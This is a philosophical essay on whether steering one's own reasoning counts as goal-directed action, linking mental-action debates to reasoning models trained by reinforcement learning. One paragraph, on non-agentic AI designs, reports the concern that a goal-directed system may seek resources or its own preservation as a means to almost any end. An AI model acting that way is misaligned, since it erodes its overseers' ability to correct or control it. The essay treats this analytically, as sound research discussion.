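# Whether directing one's own reasoning counts as goal-directed action

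## Reasoning, action and goals: what the question asks

A goal-directed action is something a system does because of the effects it tends to have, and would do differently if those effects changed. For example, a person presses a switch to light a room. Thinking seems to include such actions too, since people choose what to work on, go back over their results and decide when they have done enough. Mental actions, as philosophers call them, are performed in thought and don't require bodily movement. Philosophers disagree about how much of thinking consists of them. The dispute has become practical now that companies train AI systems to reason at length before answering.

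A system's control over its own reasoning is called cognitive agency. Metzinger (2013), a philosopher of mind, defines it in *The myth of cognitive agency* as the ability to control deliberate thought that serves a goal or task. In his account, it also involves a conscious experience of being a thinking self. A machine could have the control without the experience, so it is worth distinguishing the two.

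### Factoring 8,633

Suppose someone has to factor 8,633, that is, write it as a product of smaller whole numbers, without a calculator. The obvious method is trial division: divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, up to the square root of the number, which is just under 93. The first few primes all leave remainders. The solver drops the method and tries squares. The first whole number above the square root is 93, and 93² is 8,649, which exceeds 8,633 by 16. Since 16 is itself a square, 8,633 is a difference of two squares, and any difference of two squares splits into factors:

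8,633 = 93² − 4² = (93 − 4)(93 + 4) = 89 × 97

The solver checks the factors by multiplying 89 by 97, gets 8,633, and stops. Trial division would also have worked, but it wouldn't have found a factor until it tried 89, the last of the 24 primes below the square root of 8,633.

Much of this is reasoning in the narrow sense. The solver worked out that 93² − 8,633 is 16, that 16 is 4², and that the factors are therefore 89 and 97. Each step rests on arithmetic, and the solver has no say in whether it holds. But the solver also decided what to think about (switching from the next prime on the list to squares), whether to verify the result by multiplying back, and when to stop. A written proof that 8,633 equals 89 × 97 would leave out all three decisions, and a different solver could have made each of them differently and still reached the same factors.

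### The vocabulary of language models and reinforcement learning

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one, and adds it to the text. The chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its answer and uses as input for what it writes next. Given 8,633, a model might write out a few failed divisions, then the line about 93², then the multiplication, and then the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a chain of thought before answering.

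Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. The state is the situation a system is in, and an action is whatever it selects there. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The reward is a number that scores how well the system did. An episode is one complete run, such as a play of a game or a trip through a maze (examples from Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*). Training changes the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more probable.

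These terms apply easily to text. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action as the next token. It sets the reward to zero until the model produces a special token that ends the response, at which point the whole response receives its score. Stopping is therefore one of the available actions, like writing another word.

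In a well-known early case of such training, the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded its model R1-Zero for correct final answers and for following a required format, but did not score the content of its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's average accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew longer and came to include verification, reflection and alternative approaches, although nobody had explicitly taught it these habits. At least in its written output, a reasoning model does what the solver did with 8,633, but whether that counts as action depends on what an action is.

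### Three criteria for goal-directed action

Donald Davidson argued in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) that behaviour is an action because a reason causes it. On his account, a reason pairs a desire with a belief. For example, someone factoring a number wants the factors and believes that looking for squares may yield them sooner than more trial division. That desire and belief cause her to drop trial division. People often have several reasons that would justify what they do, but Davidson held that the reason they act for is the one that produces the behaviour.

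The causal link also has to be of the right sort. In *What we know when we act*, Kearl (2023) describes Al, a first-time darts player who aims for the bullseye, hits it on his first throw and then misses with every other dart. Al's intention caused the hit, but the hit was too lucky to count as intentional. Kearl describes the same problem for reasoning. A man believes P, and that if P then Q. A hammer blow to the head happens to rearrange his brain so that he believes Q. The new belief fits his evidence, but he has not inferred it.

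It is hard to tell which reason, if any, caused a language model's behaviour. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) borrows Davidson's distinction and requires causal evidence that an objective attributed to a model organizes its behaviour. The paper adds that an objective supplied in the prompt can account for the same behaviour as an objective of the model's own. A model that writes "let me verify this" and then multiplies 89 by 97 has stated a reason for multiplying, but this is weak evidence that the reason caused the multiplication, because the model could have learned the phrase and the habit together.

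In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt objected that causal theories define action by what happens before it, when what matters is whether the agent guides the behaviour while it is going on. A driver coasting downhill may never touch the wheel or the brake, but the car still moves under the driver's guidance because the driver is ready to intervene.

Arango-Muñoz and Bermúdez (2021), in *Intentional mind-wandering as intentional omission*, apply a similar idea to thought. Their example of a standard mental action is a person working on a hard mathematics problem, who focuses attention, checks that each step follows the rules and monitors the calculation. Metzinger likewise holds that people can suspend or end a mental action partway through, as they can a bodily one.

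Most of the solver's work passes the test. While multiplying, the solver keeps track of the digits, can catch a slip and could give up at any point. If the difference between 93² and 8,633 had been 15, the solver would have moved on to 94. Noticing that 16 is a square does less well on the test, because it happens all at once, leaving no time to steer it. Events like this lead some philosophers to doubt that much of thinking is action.

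**Sensitivity to consequences.** Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, count a system as an agent if it would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 for choosing left. If an experimenter reverses the odds on where the cheese is, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, a goal-directed mouse switches to the left. It should also switch if the original cheese odds stay in place but the floor becomes so icy that the mouse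 usually slips to the side it did not choose.

Psychologists have long used a related standard. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, describes two conditions that Heyes and Dickinson proposed. The agent must show that it knows how its behaviour relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it in some sense wants that outcome (the desire criterion). Experimenters can test for the desire by making the outcome less appealing and checking whether the behaviour declines.

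Both kinds of change are easy to imagine for the solver. If a wrong answer had no penalty and only speed counted, a goal-directed solver would skip the multiplication at the end because it would waste time. If the question were only whether 8,633 is prime, the solver could stop on seeing the 16, before working out either factor.

### Where the criteria disagree

A thermostat switches a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Few people would say it has beliefs or intentions, so it fails Davidson's criterion. It does guide the temperature in a limited sense, because it keeps measuring and correcting it. But Frankfurt required guidance by an agent, and whether a feedback loop provides that is disputed.

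It is clearer whether a thermostat is an agent if the test is whether it can adapt when its actions have different consequences. Kenton and colleagues imagine that someone replaces the heating mechanism with one that cools. The thermostat keeps switching as before and makes a cold room colder, so it is not an agent. It responds to the temperature but cannot respond to a change in how its own switching affects the temperature. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) excludes thermostats for the same reason. The thermostat's designers could have responded to the change if they had known about it, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

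Habits meet a different subset of the criteria. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice learned to press a lever for a flavoured liquid food. Before a test, the experimenters let them feed for 45 minutes on either the flavour the lever had delivered or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the lever's flavour, which marks their pressing as goal-directed. A habit persists whatever the outcome is currently worth.

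Yet a habit can pass the other two criteria. Kearl counts a distracted driver's trip home from work as intentional, and the driver steers and brakes throughout. But the same driver may well go straight home on an evening when they needed to stop at the shops. Checking can become a habit too. A pupil drilled to check every factorization by multiplying back may do so carefully, and for a reason the pupil would endorse, yet still do it after the teacher says that mistakes no longer matter.

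Habits can be hard to distinguish from goal-directed actions. Some earlier experiments appeared to show people forming habits after a single day of training, because many kept pressing keys for a food they had just eaten their fill of. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the food. They used money instead of food, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss, and tested 107 participants after one or three days of training. Most responded in a goal-directed way. Apparent habits were more common among participants for whom the devaluation had worked less well and among those who had misunderstood the instructions.

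Tests of AI systems face a similar problem. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cautions that a system that keeps failing at a goal may still be pursuing it but lack the ability to reach it. So a reasoning model that keeps checking its arithmetic after a user has told it not to might be doing so out of habit, or it might not have taken in the instruction.

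According to Kenton and colleagues, the training process in reinforcement learning is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because the policy is frozen and would need retraining to adapt. This doesn't fit language models well, because their policies take text as input. A user can tell a model in the prompt that errors now have very serious consequences. If the model then checks more, it has adapted to a change in consequences without retraining, and it seems right to credit the model itself with that sensitivity.

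Of the three criteria, sensitivity to consequences is the most useful for comparing people with machines. Experimenters can vary consequences without first settling whether a system has intentions, and even a thermostat meets the thin version of the guidance criterion. Sensitivity to consequences still requires Davidson's "because", since a system that changes its behaviour for an unrelated reason at the same time as the consequences change has not responded to them.

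### Two questions

Whether directing one's own reasoning is action at all is a separate question from whether it differs in kind from action on external states, meaning conditions outside the reasoning process. In the example, someone might hold that the decision to check 89 × 97 is an action in exactly the same sense as pressing a switch, and that the two differ only in what they change. Pezzulo (2018), in a commentary on *The Problem of Mental Action*, notes that mental actions do not modify the external environment directly, which is not in dispute. Someone else could agree that checking is an action but think that control over thought works differently, since the solver can decide to multiply but cannot decide that the product will come out right. A sceptic about mental action would reject both positions and say that most of what happened in the solver's head was not something the solver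 did.

Sutton and Barto's remark that a goal must lie outside the agent's direct control bears on the second question. The solver's goal meets that condition, because whether 89 × 97 equals 8,633 is not up to the solver. But the solver can reach the goal without changing anything outside its head. A thinker can therefore aim at something it does not control without aiming to alter any external state, which is the main reason to suspect that an agent might have one of the two kinds of agency without the other.

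The answers matter for proposals to build AI that answers questions without being an agent. Such designs are appealing because they seem safer. Kenton and colleagues point out that competent pursuit of a goal can become harmful in situations the designers did not anticipate, and that a system may seek resources or its own preservation as a means to almost any end. But to answer hard questions well, a system must direct its thinking by dropping failing methods, checking doubtful steps and recognising when it is done. If directing thought is ordinary goal-directed action, training a system to reason well already trains an agent, and its designers can only limit what that agent has access to. If it is a different kind of thing, or if a system's only goal can be to get the answer right, then a very capable reasoner with no goals in the outside world remains possible.

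## Choosing what to think about: how much of thinking is done on purpose

The solver who factored 8,633 chose to work with squares, but the fact that 16 is a square simply came to mind. Galen Strawson (2003) argued in *Mental ballistics* that nearly all thinking happens this way. He accepts that people act when they put a question to themselves or return to it after drifting off, but he holds that the thoughts that follow just come to them.

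### Strawson's argument

Strawson begins with what people do when they want to work out something difficult. They may focus on the problem by silently repeating key words, going back over inferences or refreshing a mental picture. They may also bring their attention back when it wanders, stop to go back to thoughts that came too quickly, or deliberately clear their minds so that a thought can come. He thinks these are often genuine actions, but that they only prepare the mind to think.

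One argument against counting the having of a thought as an action starts from the premise that an event is an action only if someone intentionally controls it. A person who sets out to think about something supplies a specification, such as a question or a description. A process outside the person's control then produces a thought that fits, and the person can only wait for it. So supplying the specification may be an action, but having the thought is not.

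One of Strawson's examples is imagining a spangled pink elephant. The description fixes what the image should be of, and then an image appears. He allows that the imagining is intentional to the extent that it fits the description, but he finds no further control in it. He compares this to throwing a dart, where the throw is an action but the dart's entering the board is not another one. He takes the same view of decisions. Considerations for and against come up automatically because the person needs to decide, and sometimes the person cannot stop them. He calls even the final choice a "distinctively rational reflex".

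On this account, the solver did much less on purpose than it seemed. Even the switch to squares was at most partly deliberate, because the solver may have looked for a better method on purpose, but the idea of using squares had to occur to them. When they multiplied 89 by 97, they chose to work on the problem, but the digits came to mind without being chosen.

Seli (2017), in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity*, separates two arguments for this position. The first is that people do not intentionally control the results of thinking, such as judgements, decisions and creative ideas. The second appeals to what thinking feels like. There is reason to distrust the second argument because, as Metzinger points out, people can misreport their own control over thought. Someone who says "I realised I was daydreaming and brought my attention back" may be describing a shift that happened by itself.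 If people can wrongly feel in control, they can presumably wrongly feel passive too. The position therefore depends on the argument from control.

### Intending a thought before having it

A well-known puzzle appears to support Strawson. Suppose someone intends to think, for the first time, that 8,633 is 89 × 97. To intend to think exactly that, they must already have it in mind, so the intention comes too late. By contrast, a person can intend to raise an arm while it hangs at their side. A review of the collection *Mental Actions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews presents the puzzle but concedes that some philosophers will deny that the difficulty is special to thought.

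The puzzle applies only to intentions that spell out the whole of a thought the person hasn't yet had. People can still think a thought again on purpose, as they do when they go back over a proof. They can also intend to think about a topic, such as squares, without knowing what they will think about it. In *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*, Wu gives the example of trying to remember someone's name. A person can intend to remember the name, but can't intend to remember that it is "John", since that would already be remembering it.

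Alfred Mele's case of naming animals has the same structure. A person tries to think of several animals whose names begin with G. "Goat" comes to mind, then "gorilla". According to Mele, the person intentionally tried to get themselves to think of some animals beginning with G. They did not intend to think of a goat in particular, so thinking of the goat was a result of that action and not an action itself.

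Mele therefore agrees with Strawson about the moment an answer comes to mind, and holds more generally that remembering something is never an action. But he allows that a person can do much more than set a question and wait. Someone trying to think of seven animals whose names begin with a particular letter can run through farm animals and then zoo animals, keep count, and reject "jackal" because it begins with the wrong letter. Wu says that he and Mele agree if "bringing it about" refers to this whole process, and disagree if it refers only to the preparation. The person is active for most of the search for seven animals, whereas answering "What is the capital of Britain?" involves hardly any process.

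### Whether conclusions are actions

Christopher Peacocke counts judging and deciding as actions. In one of his examples, a person is asked who was prime minister of Czechoslovakia when the Soviet Union invaded, searches their memory, comes up with Dubček, and judges that it was him. (Dubček led the Communist Party and the prime minister was Oldřich Černík, but mistaken judgements raise the same question as correct ones.) In *Mental action and self-awareness* (2009), Peacocke bases his argument on how people know what their bodies are doing. People can be aware of raising an arm without perceiving it, and he thinks they are aware of their own mental actions in the same way.

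If judging comes with this kind of awareness, that is a reason to class it as an action, like raising an arm. But Strawson examines the same experiences and finds thoughts that merely happen, so introspection is unlikely to settle the disagreement.

Fabian Dorsch takes a middle position in *Judging and the Scope of Mental Agency*. People can imagine things at will but cannot judge at will, because they experience a judgement as a response to evidence. Judging may still be an indirect action, like breaking a window by throwing a stone. The thrower breaks the window without controlling the glass.

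Dorsch uses Strawson's dart example against him. Although the dart's entering the board is not an action, hitting the board is, and people naturally say that the thrower hit it. In the same way, the solver worked out the factors even if the final realisation was not a separate act. Some philosophers think people also have a more direct kind of control over their conclusions, which they exercise by settling the question itself, but Dorsch's comparison doesn't depend on that.

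### Selection by attention

Wu objects that Strawson's view rules out even the mental actions he allows. Setting one's mind at a problem involves picturing words and rehearsing inferences, which are cases of imagining and reasoning. If imagining and reasoning merely happen, then so does setting one's mind at a problem.

The same argument would imply that there are no bodily actions. Someone who reaches for a glass does not choose the exact path of the hand, the force of the grip or the order in which the muscles contract. If an event with unchosen details cannot be an action, reaching for a glass is not an action. Wu attributes this problem to three claims that each look reasonable: that automatic processes pervade human behaviour, that action requires control, and that whatever is automatic is not controlled.

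Wu keeps all three by applying control and automaticity to particular features of what a person does. A person controls a feature of their action if the action has that feature because they intended it to. Any feature they did not intend is automatic. For example, someone who intends to imagine a pink elephant controls the fact that they imagine an elephant and that it is pink, but if they imagine it facing left without intending to, that feature is automatic. If every feature of an event is automatic, the person is passive and has not acted. A pianist who has practised a difficult left-hand passage until they can play it automatically no longer controls the individual notes, but still controls the performance of the piece.

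On this view, intentions solve a problem of selection. Wu describes a mathematics student in an exam who has a huge number of propositions in memory and could do many things with each. She could use an axiom of set theory in a proof, think about how to lay it out in a journal article or put it into a catchy jingle. Because she intends to solve the exam problem, the right axiom comes to mind and she uses it in the proof. Wu identifies this selection with attention, following William James's description of attention as the mind taking hold of one of several possible trains of thought.

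In *Attention as Selection for Action*, Henry raises a dilemma for this account. If attending is an action, it needs a prior act of attention to select it, and so on without end. If it is a reflex, the agent seems to have no role. Wu can reply to the first half that the selection is part of the action, just as moving the fingers is part of tying a shoelace rather than something the person has to do first. The second half is harder to answer. Wu has to say that the agent plays their role when their intention shapes what comes to mind, and Strawson could reply that this is the very mechanism the thinker waits on.

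Strawson and Wu largely agree about what happens. The intention comes first, and a thought that fits it follows automatically. Strawson demands some further control, but Wu says that no such control exists in thought or in movement. Wu's position is stronger on this point, because Strawson does not demand such control of someone reaching for a glass. But Wu's defence covers only searching, imagining and deliberating. Wu assumes for the sake of argument that nobody can intend to reach a particular judgement or decision. On that assumption, judging is the automatic end of an extended action.

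Michael Brent finds several types of mental action within a single exercise of attention. This seems true of the solver, who has to turn to squares, stay with them and resist going back to the list of primes. But Strawson could accept all of these as setting and refocusing the mind. Brent's point shows that thinkers do more things, but not that they also produce the thoughts that come to them.

### Inner speech

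Strawson's picture suggests that a thought forms out of sight and then appears. Frankfort (2024), in *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, argues that when we think in words, there is no such thought beforehand. He holds that thinking in words is an act of silent speech, and that producing the sentence helps to determine what the thought is. Much of his case rests on the continuity between silent and spoken language, which seem to share planning and motor control processes. People seldom rehearse their sentences in conversation, yet they speak intentionally.

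Frankfort explains how this works with the distinction between basic and non-basic actions. A person performs a non-basic action by doing something else, as when they light a room by pressing a switch, while a basic action is one they perform directly. Deliberating about what to order in a restaurant is non-basic, because the person does it by saying things silently to themselves. Each of these utterances is a basic action, and it needs no intention of its own because its part in reaching the decision makes it intentional. If Frankfort is right, the puzzle about intending a thought is much less serious, since a person can say something to themselves on purpose without planning the words first.

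An obvious objection from experience is that a person who silently asks "What shall I have?" seems to be doing something, whereas the answer just comes, or fails to come. Keith Frankish concludes that reasoning is only partly intentional, and that the intentional part is asking the questions. Frankfort thinks that both asking and answering are intentional, and that answering feels passive because reasoning is exploratory.

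Someone feeling around in a bag for their keys doesn't know what their fingers will touch next, so the touching may feel like something that happens to them, but they are moving their fingers on purpose. This supports Frankfort up to a point. However, the searcher doesn't control whether they touch the keys in the way they control their fingers, and reaching an answer could be like touching the keys or like moving the fingers. When the solver silently says "63" while multiplying 7 by 9, saying it is plausibly an action, but the solver didn't choose what the answer would be.

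The theory also leaves out some thinking. Frankfort accepts that some people report thinking without words, and that words sometimes come to mind for no purpose. Noticing that 16 is a square may not involve words. Frankfort and Wu both accept that some intentions form without deliberation. If every intention came from earlier deliberate thought, that thought would need its own intention, and nobody could ever begin.

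### Muscle movements and thoughts

A tennis player chooses to hit a backhand down the line but relies on training for the muscle movements. A speaker chooses to make a point without paying attention to the tongue. Both are still agents in what they do. If thoughts arise the way muscle movements do, the fact that we don't choose each one is no reason to treat thinking differently from other action.

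But the tennis player can say in advance which shot they mean to play, and the details they leave out don't matter to them as long as the ball goes where they want. The solver could not say in advance what the factors were, because finding them was the task, and anyone able to specify them would already have solved the problem.

This difference has more to do with searching than with thinking. People looking for lost keys cannot choose to find them in a coat pocket either, and looking for keys is clearly an action. Some thinking also involves little searching. Someone who silently recites a poem they know well is carrying out a plan, much as the tennis player is. The difference is therefore between finding and doing, and both occur in thought and in bodily action.

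People still cannot plan a new thought as exactly as they can plan a new bodily movement, because deciding on the exact thought would already be having it. This limits only how precisely they can plan their thoughts. They can still choose a question and a method, and change either when it is not working.

### Whether a wandering mind is doing anything

Thoughts also arrive during mind-wandering, but the thinker seems to do almost nothing about them. Zachary Irving argues in *Mind-wandering is unguided attention* (2016) that mind-wandering lacks guidance. A person's attention is guided if they would feel pulled back when distracted. *Mind-Wandering*, a survey that favours this account, illustrates it with Yifan, a student following a lecture. Another student's texting distracts her, and after a moment of frustration she returns to the lecture. By contrast, when a student's thoughts drift from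 groceries to a camping trip, nothing pulls them back to the groceries.

Irving's theory that mind-wandering is unguided thought has some experimental support. The survey reports three studies with 822 participants, who read descriptions of a character's thoughts and rated whether the character's mind was wandering. The theory explained between four and twenty times as much of the variation in ratings as rival theories did, which define mind-wandering as thought that is unrelated to the current task, unintentional or independent of what the person perceives. But this is evidence about what people mean by "mind-wandering", and people could agree on the word while being wrong about how passive the state is.

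Two findings suggest that mind-wandering is not entirely passive. People often report letting their minds wander on purpose, for instance during a boring lecture. Their goals also influence where their minds go. Morsella and colleagues (2010) told some participants to be ready for questions about American states and then gave them a different task. About 70% of them found their minds wandering to American geography. Irving concludes that mind-wandering lies between action and passivity, because goals can start it or make some topics more likely, but nothing keeps it on a particular topic.

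In *Attention and Voluntariness in the Wandering Mind*, Yair Levy offers two counterexamples to Irving's view that mind-wandering is unguided attention. In the first, a person on a treadmill watches a mildly interesting television show to the end. Their attention is unguided, because anything more striking would have drawn it away without their feeling pulled back. But nothing more striking happens, so their mind never wanders. In the second, a person reading a novel slips into daydreams about becoming a celebrity chef. They keep feeling pulled back to the book, which meets Irving's test for guidance, but they can't resist the daydream and their mind wanders anyway. Levy proposes instead that in mind-wandering a person voluntarily lets other forces direct their attention. Arango-Muñoz and Bermúdez hold the related view that deliberate mind-wandering is an intentional omission.

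Rumination poses a further problem if guidance is meant to mark what people do on purpose. When someone brooding over a quarrel thinks briefly about the shopping, they will feel pulled back to the quarrel. The survey counts this as guidance by emotion, even though the person may hate the brooding and be unable to stop. Frankfurt required guidance by the agent, and guidance by a mood does not obviously meet that requirement.

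Other philosophers think mind-wandering is active throughout. Peter Carruthers, in *Mental actions*, compares it to wandering around a city, where each turn at a corner is an action even if the walk has no destination. He thinks mind-wandering feels passive because common sense does not clearly recognise wondering, remembering and imagining as actions. A related proposal is that mind-wandering is guided, because the mind monitors and regulates it in ways that serve the person's goals. Morsella's result fits this proposal but does not show who or what does the guiding. Being told about a quiz could make geography more likely to come to mind without the person steering their thoughts. A better test would be to cancel the quiz, see whether the thoughts about geography stop, and then ask whether participants could have stopped them earlier.

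### How much of the time people control their thinking

Metzinger says that people lack control over their thinking for roughly two thirds of their conscious lives, a figure he repeats in *M-Autonomy* (2015). By control he means that a person can suspend or end what is going on in their mind, and knows that they can. He believes philosophers overlook how rare this is because they take their own concentrated work as the model for all thinking.

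His estimate combines studies of mind-wandering with studies of sleep. He puts mind-wandering at 30–50% of waking life and uses 40% for the calculation. For sleep, he uses the share of awakenings after which people report some experience, which is 81.9% for REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, and 43% for non-REM sleep. He treats all experience during sleep as uncontrolled because dreamers rarely know they are dreaming.

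| Part of the day | Minutes | Conscious minutes | Minutes with control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | 960 | 960 | 576 |
| REM sleep | 105 | 86 | 0 |
| Other sleep | 375 | 161 | 0 |
| Total | 1,440 | 1,207 | 576 |

These figures do not add up to two thirds. People lack control for 631 of the 1,207 conscious minutes, or about 52%. The share rises to 60% if the calculation includes unconscious sleep. It also reaches about 60% of conscious time if mind-wandering takes up 50% of waking life, the top of Metzinger's range. He leaves out illness, intoxication and early childhood, which would raise the figure. But by his own numbers, people are in control for 60% of their waking hours.

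The waking figure is doubtful. Researchers usually measure mind-wandering by interrupting people and asking whether their thoughts were on the task. A student who spends a lecture solving calculus homework in their head would count as mind-wandering, though they are thinking hard and could stop whenever they liked. Up to 40% of reports in laboratory studies describe the wandering as intentional, and many people say they knew about it at the time, which Metzinger's account rules out. The measure can also miss undirected thinking. The person on the treadmill is not mind-wandering, but they don't seem to be directing their thoughts either.

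Even a perfect measurement would not settle the disagreement between Metzinger and Strawson, because they mean different things by control. Someone multiplying 89 by 97 knows they can stop at any moment, so Metzinger would count the whole calculation as controlled. Strawson would still say that the digits just come to mind. Metzinger also describes a student who drifts into a pleasant fantasy during a lecture, occasionally nudges it in a better direction, and then lets it run again. Someone working hard on a factoring problem may be doing much the same thing, but nudging more often and able to tell whether the nudges have helped.

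## Reaching a conclusion and managing an inquiry: two kinds of control

Someone who has just factored 8,633 can decide to multiply the factors back together, but they cannot decide to believe that 8,633 is prime, even for a large prize. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi has used this contrast to build what is probably the strongest case that people control their own minds differently from how they control things.

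### Settling a question and managing a mind

In *Controlling Attitudes*, Hieronymi (2004) distinguishes two ways of controlling a belief. One is evaluative control, which people exercise when they change a belief by reconsidering what is true. For example, someone expects the drive to the airport to take forty-five minutes, learns that they must leave at rush hour, and works out the time again. Once they have answered the question, they already have the new belief. Deciding to act, by contrast, does not complete the action. A person who decides to change their shoes is still wearing the old pair, and even someone who decides to raise a hand may find that their arm has gone numb.

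Managerial control is the kind people have over cups and cars. They think about how the thing should be and then make it that way. Hieronymi (2013), in *Reflection and Responsibility*, gives the example of an untidy apartment, which reflects on its owner because it is the owner's to manage. People can manage their beliefs too. Someone kept awake by worry about whether their friends got home through a storm can phone them to find out. Someone who wants to believe that the lights are on in their office can go in and switch them on.

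Hieronymi thinks managerial control cannot be the only kind. She told Richard Marshall in an interview that if it were, people could control their decisions only by making further decisions about them, and so on without end. She admits that evaluative control is strange, since people can exercise it without intending to or even noticing.

### Why nobody can believe for a prize

Bernard Williams argued that beliefs aim at truth, so nobody could acquire a belief regardless of its truth, remember doing so, and still regard it as a belief. Jonathan Bennett replied by imagining a community, Credam, whose members can will themselves to believe something they had thought plausible but rejected. They then forget having done so. They know they have this ability, but they can never identify a current belief that came from it.

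Hieronymi accepts that Credamites are possible but denies that they believe at will. She argues that people are answerable for their beliefs and their intentional actions in different ways. Someone who believes that the butler is innocent can be asked why they think so, and only considerations that bear on his innocence count as an answer, whereas someone who acts intentionally can be asked why the action was worth doing.

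Suppose a Credamite's life depends on giving convincing testimony that the butler is innocent. He decides to believe it, but his special ability fails. We can sensibly ask him why he wanted the belief, but not why he thinks the butler is innocent, because he doesn't. *Believing at Will* (Hieronymi, 2009) contrasts this with an ordinary action, making soup. A person who decides to make soup has to answer from that moment for everything it involves, including the dirty pot, even if they never reach the stove. But the Credamite has to answer for thinking the butler innocent only if his attempt works. The belief is therefore something he produces, like the soup, rather than part of what he does.

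For believing to be an action in its own right, someone would have to settle whether a butler is innocent by relying on reasons they think are irrelevant to his innocence. Hieronymi compares this to subtracting two by adding one. Producing the belief faster would not make believing an action. A god who could make soup just by deciding to would find it easier than other cooks do, but the soup would still be a product of the god's action.

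The prize for believing that 8,633 is prime fails for this reason. The money can make the solver want the belief, which might lead them to visit a hypnotist, but it cannot convince them that the number is prime. They also cannot make the belief true, as the person with the office lights can, because nobody can make 8,633 prime.

Intentions work in a similar way. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin causes a day of illness, and the winner keeps the money without having to drink it. The money is a reason to have the intention but not to drink, so it is hard to see how anyone could form the intention. Hieronymi concludes that people cannot intend at will any more than they can believe at will, which means that the obstacle is not unique to beliefs and their connection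 with truth.

### Choosing a method, checking and stopping

In the storm example, the wish to sleep is a good reason to phone and to keep trying if nobody answers, but not a reason to conclude that the friends are safe. On Hieronymi's account, practical reasons support carrying out an investigation, but only evidence can support a particular result.

The same distinction applies to the solver's decisions. A deadline is a reason to drop trial division for something quicker, and a penalty for wrong answers is a reason to multiply back. The solver might stop because dinner is ready. None of these reasons bears on whether 89 × 97 is 8,633. Someone who offered the solver ten pounds to try squares, check the product or stop early could also reasonably expect them to do it. How to weigh the time and effort a check takes against its benefits is a separate problem with its own mathematics.

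It is less clear that "managerial" is the right word for all of this. When the solver tries squares, they are thinking about 8,633, not their own mind, and they aren't trying to give themselves any particular belief. They do want to end up knowing the factors, though, so in a thin sense they are trying to change their own state of mind. More importantly, they can try squares for any reason that makes doing so seem worthwhile, as with any ordinary action.

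Stopping an inquiry is different from accepting an answer, even though people often do both at the same moment. A solver who gives up stops without accepting any answer, and one who goes on to check the factors by multiplying them may have already accepted them.

### Norms for inquiring and norms for believing

*Inquiry and the epistemic* describes a similar distinction that epistemologists have traditionally drawn, between epistemic norms, which govern what people believe, and zetetic norms (from a Greek verb for seeking), which govern how they inquire. Jane Friedman (2020) argues that the two kinds of norms conflict. In her main example, she wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has, so she sits outside Grand Central Terminal and counts them. This takes an hour of concentration, during which the people and traffic around her supply evidence for many other beliefs. Familiar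 epistemic norms permit her to form these beliefs, but doing so would ruin the count.

According to Haziza's *Reconciling the Epistemic and the Zetetic*, the opposing norm is that people ought to take the necessary means to resolving their inquiries. Friedman responds by giving up the familiar norms and treating norms of inquiry as the only genuine epistemic norms. This would threaten Hieronymi's distinction, because the question of what to believe would become part of the question of how to run an inquiry well.

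But the example seems to show only that Friedman has to manage her attention. Counting the windows gives her a reason to ignore a conversation beside her, but no reason to doubt what the speakers are saying. If she clearly hears that a train is late, she will probably believe it whether or not this helps her count. Falbo (2023), in *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?*, argues that norms of inquiry are practical and not distinctively epistemic, which fits Hieronymi's division better than Friedman's proposal does.

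### Checking what one already knows

Friedman has also argued that someone who knows the answer to a question should not inquire into it. Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, sets out the reasoning. Double-checking is a form of inquiry, and on Friedman's account anyone who inquires has suspended judgement. Nobody should believe something while suspending judgement about it, so nobody should believe an answer, as knowledge requires, while double-checking it. Yet Friedman also says that a check is a re-check only if the person already thinks the answer is right, and she regards re-checking as a sensible way to maintain beliefs.

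Woodard thinks people can rationally check an answer they already know. For example, Riley, who is good at algebra, solves an exam question and so knows that x = 15. After finishing the exam, Riley puts 15 back into the original equation and becomes more confident. Checking can also protect a belief against different sources of error. Biologists who had found dense bodies in blood platelets with light microscopes could look again with electron microscopes, which rely on different physical processes. Multiplying 89 by 97 likewise helps the solver, because it could expose a slip in the subtraction that produced the factors.

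Woodard rejects the premise that inquiry requires suspended judgement. It requires only some openness, such as a willingness to be proved wrong, and a person can be open in this way about something they believe. Suppose two students know the same exam answers, but only the better-prepared one has time to check them. If checking meant giving up knowledge, she would, oddly, know less than the other student while she checked.

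In *Inquiring and Making Sure*, Haziza offers another explanation of why such checks are rational, arguing that people who double-check are still aiming at knowledge, because it can be rational to pursue an aim one has already achieved. For example, it is rational for Beth to knock on Ann's door at seven to wake her for an interview, unaware that Ann woke two minutes earlier. Likewise, a surgeon who knows that she must remove the left kidney may reread the file to make sure that she knows.

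On either account, the surgeon can keep her answer while acting to test it. The harm a mistake would do gives her a reason to open the file, but it is not evidence that the file lists the other kidney. One would expect this if the reasons for checking an answer differ from the reasons for concluding that it is correct.

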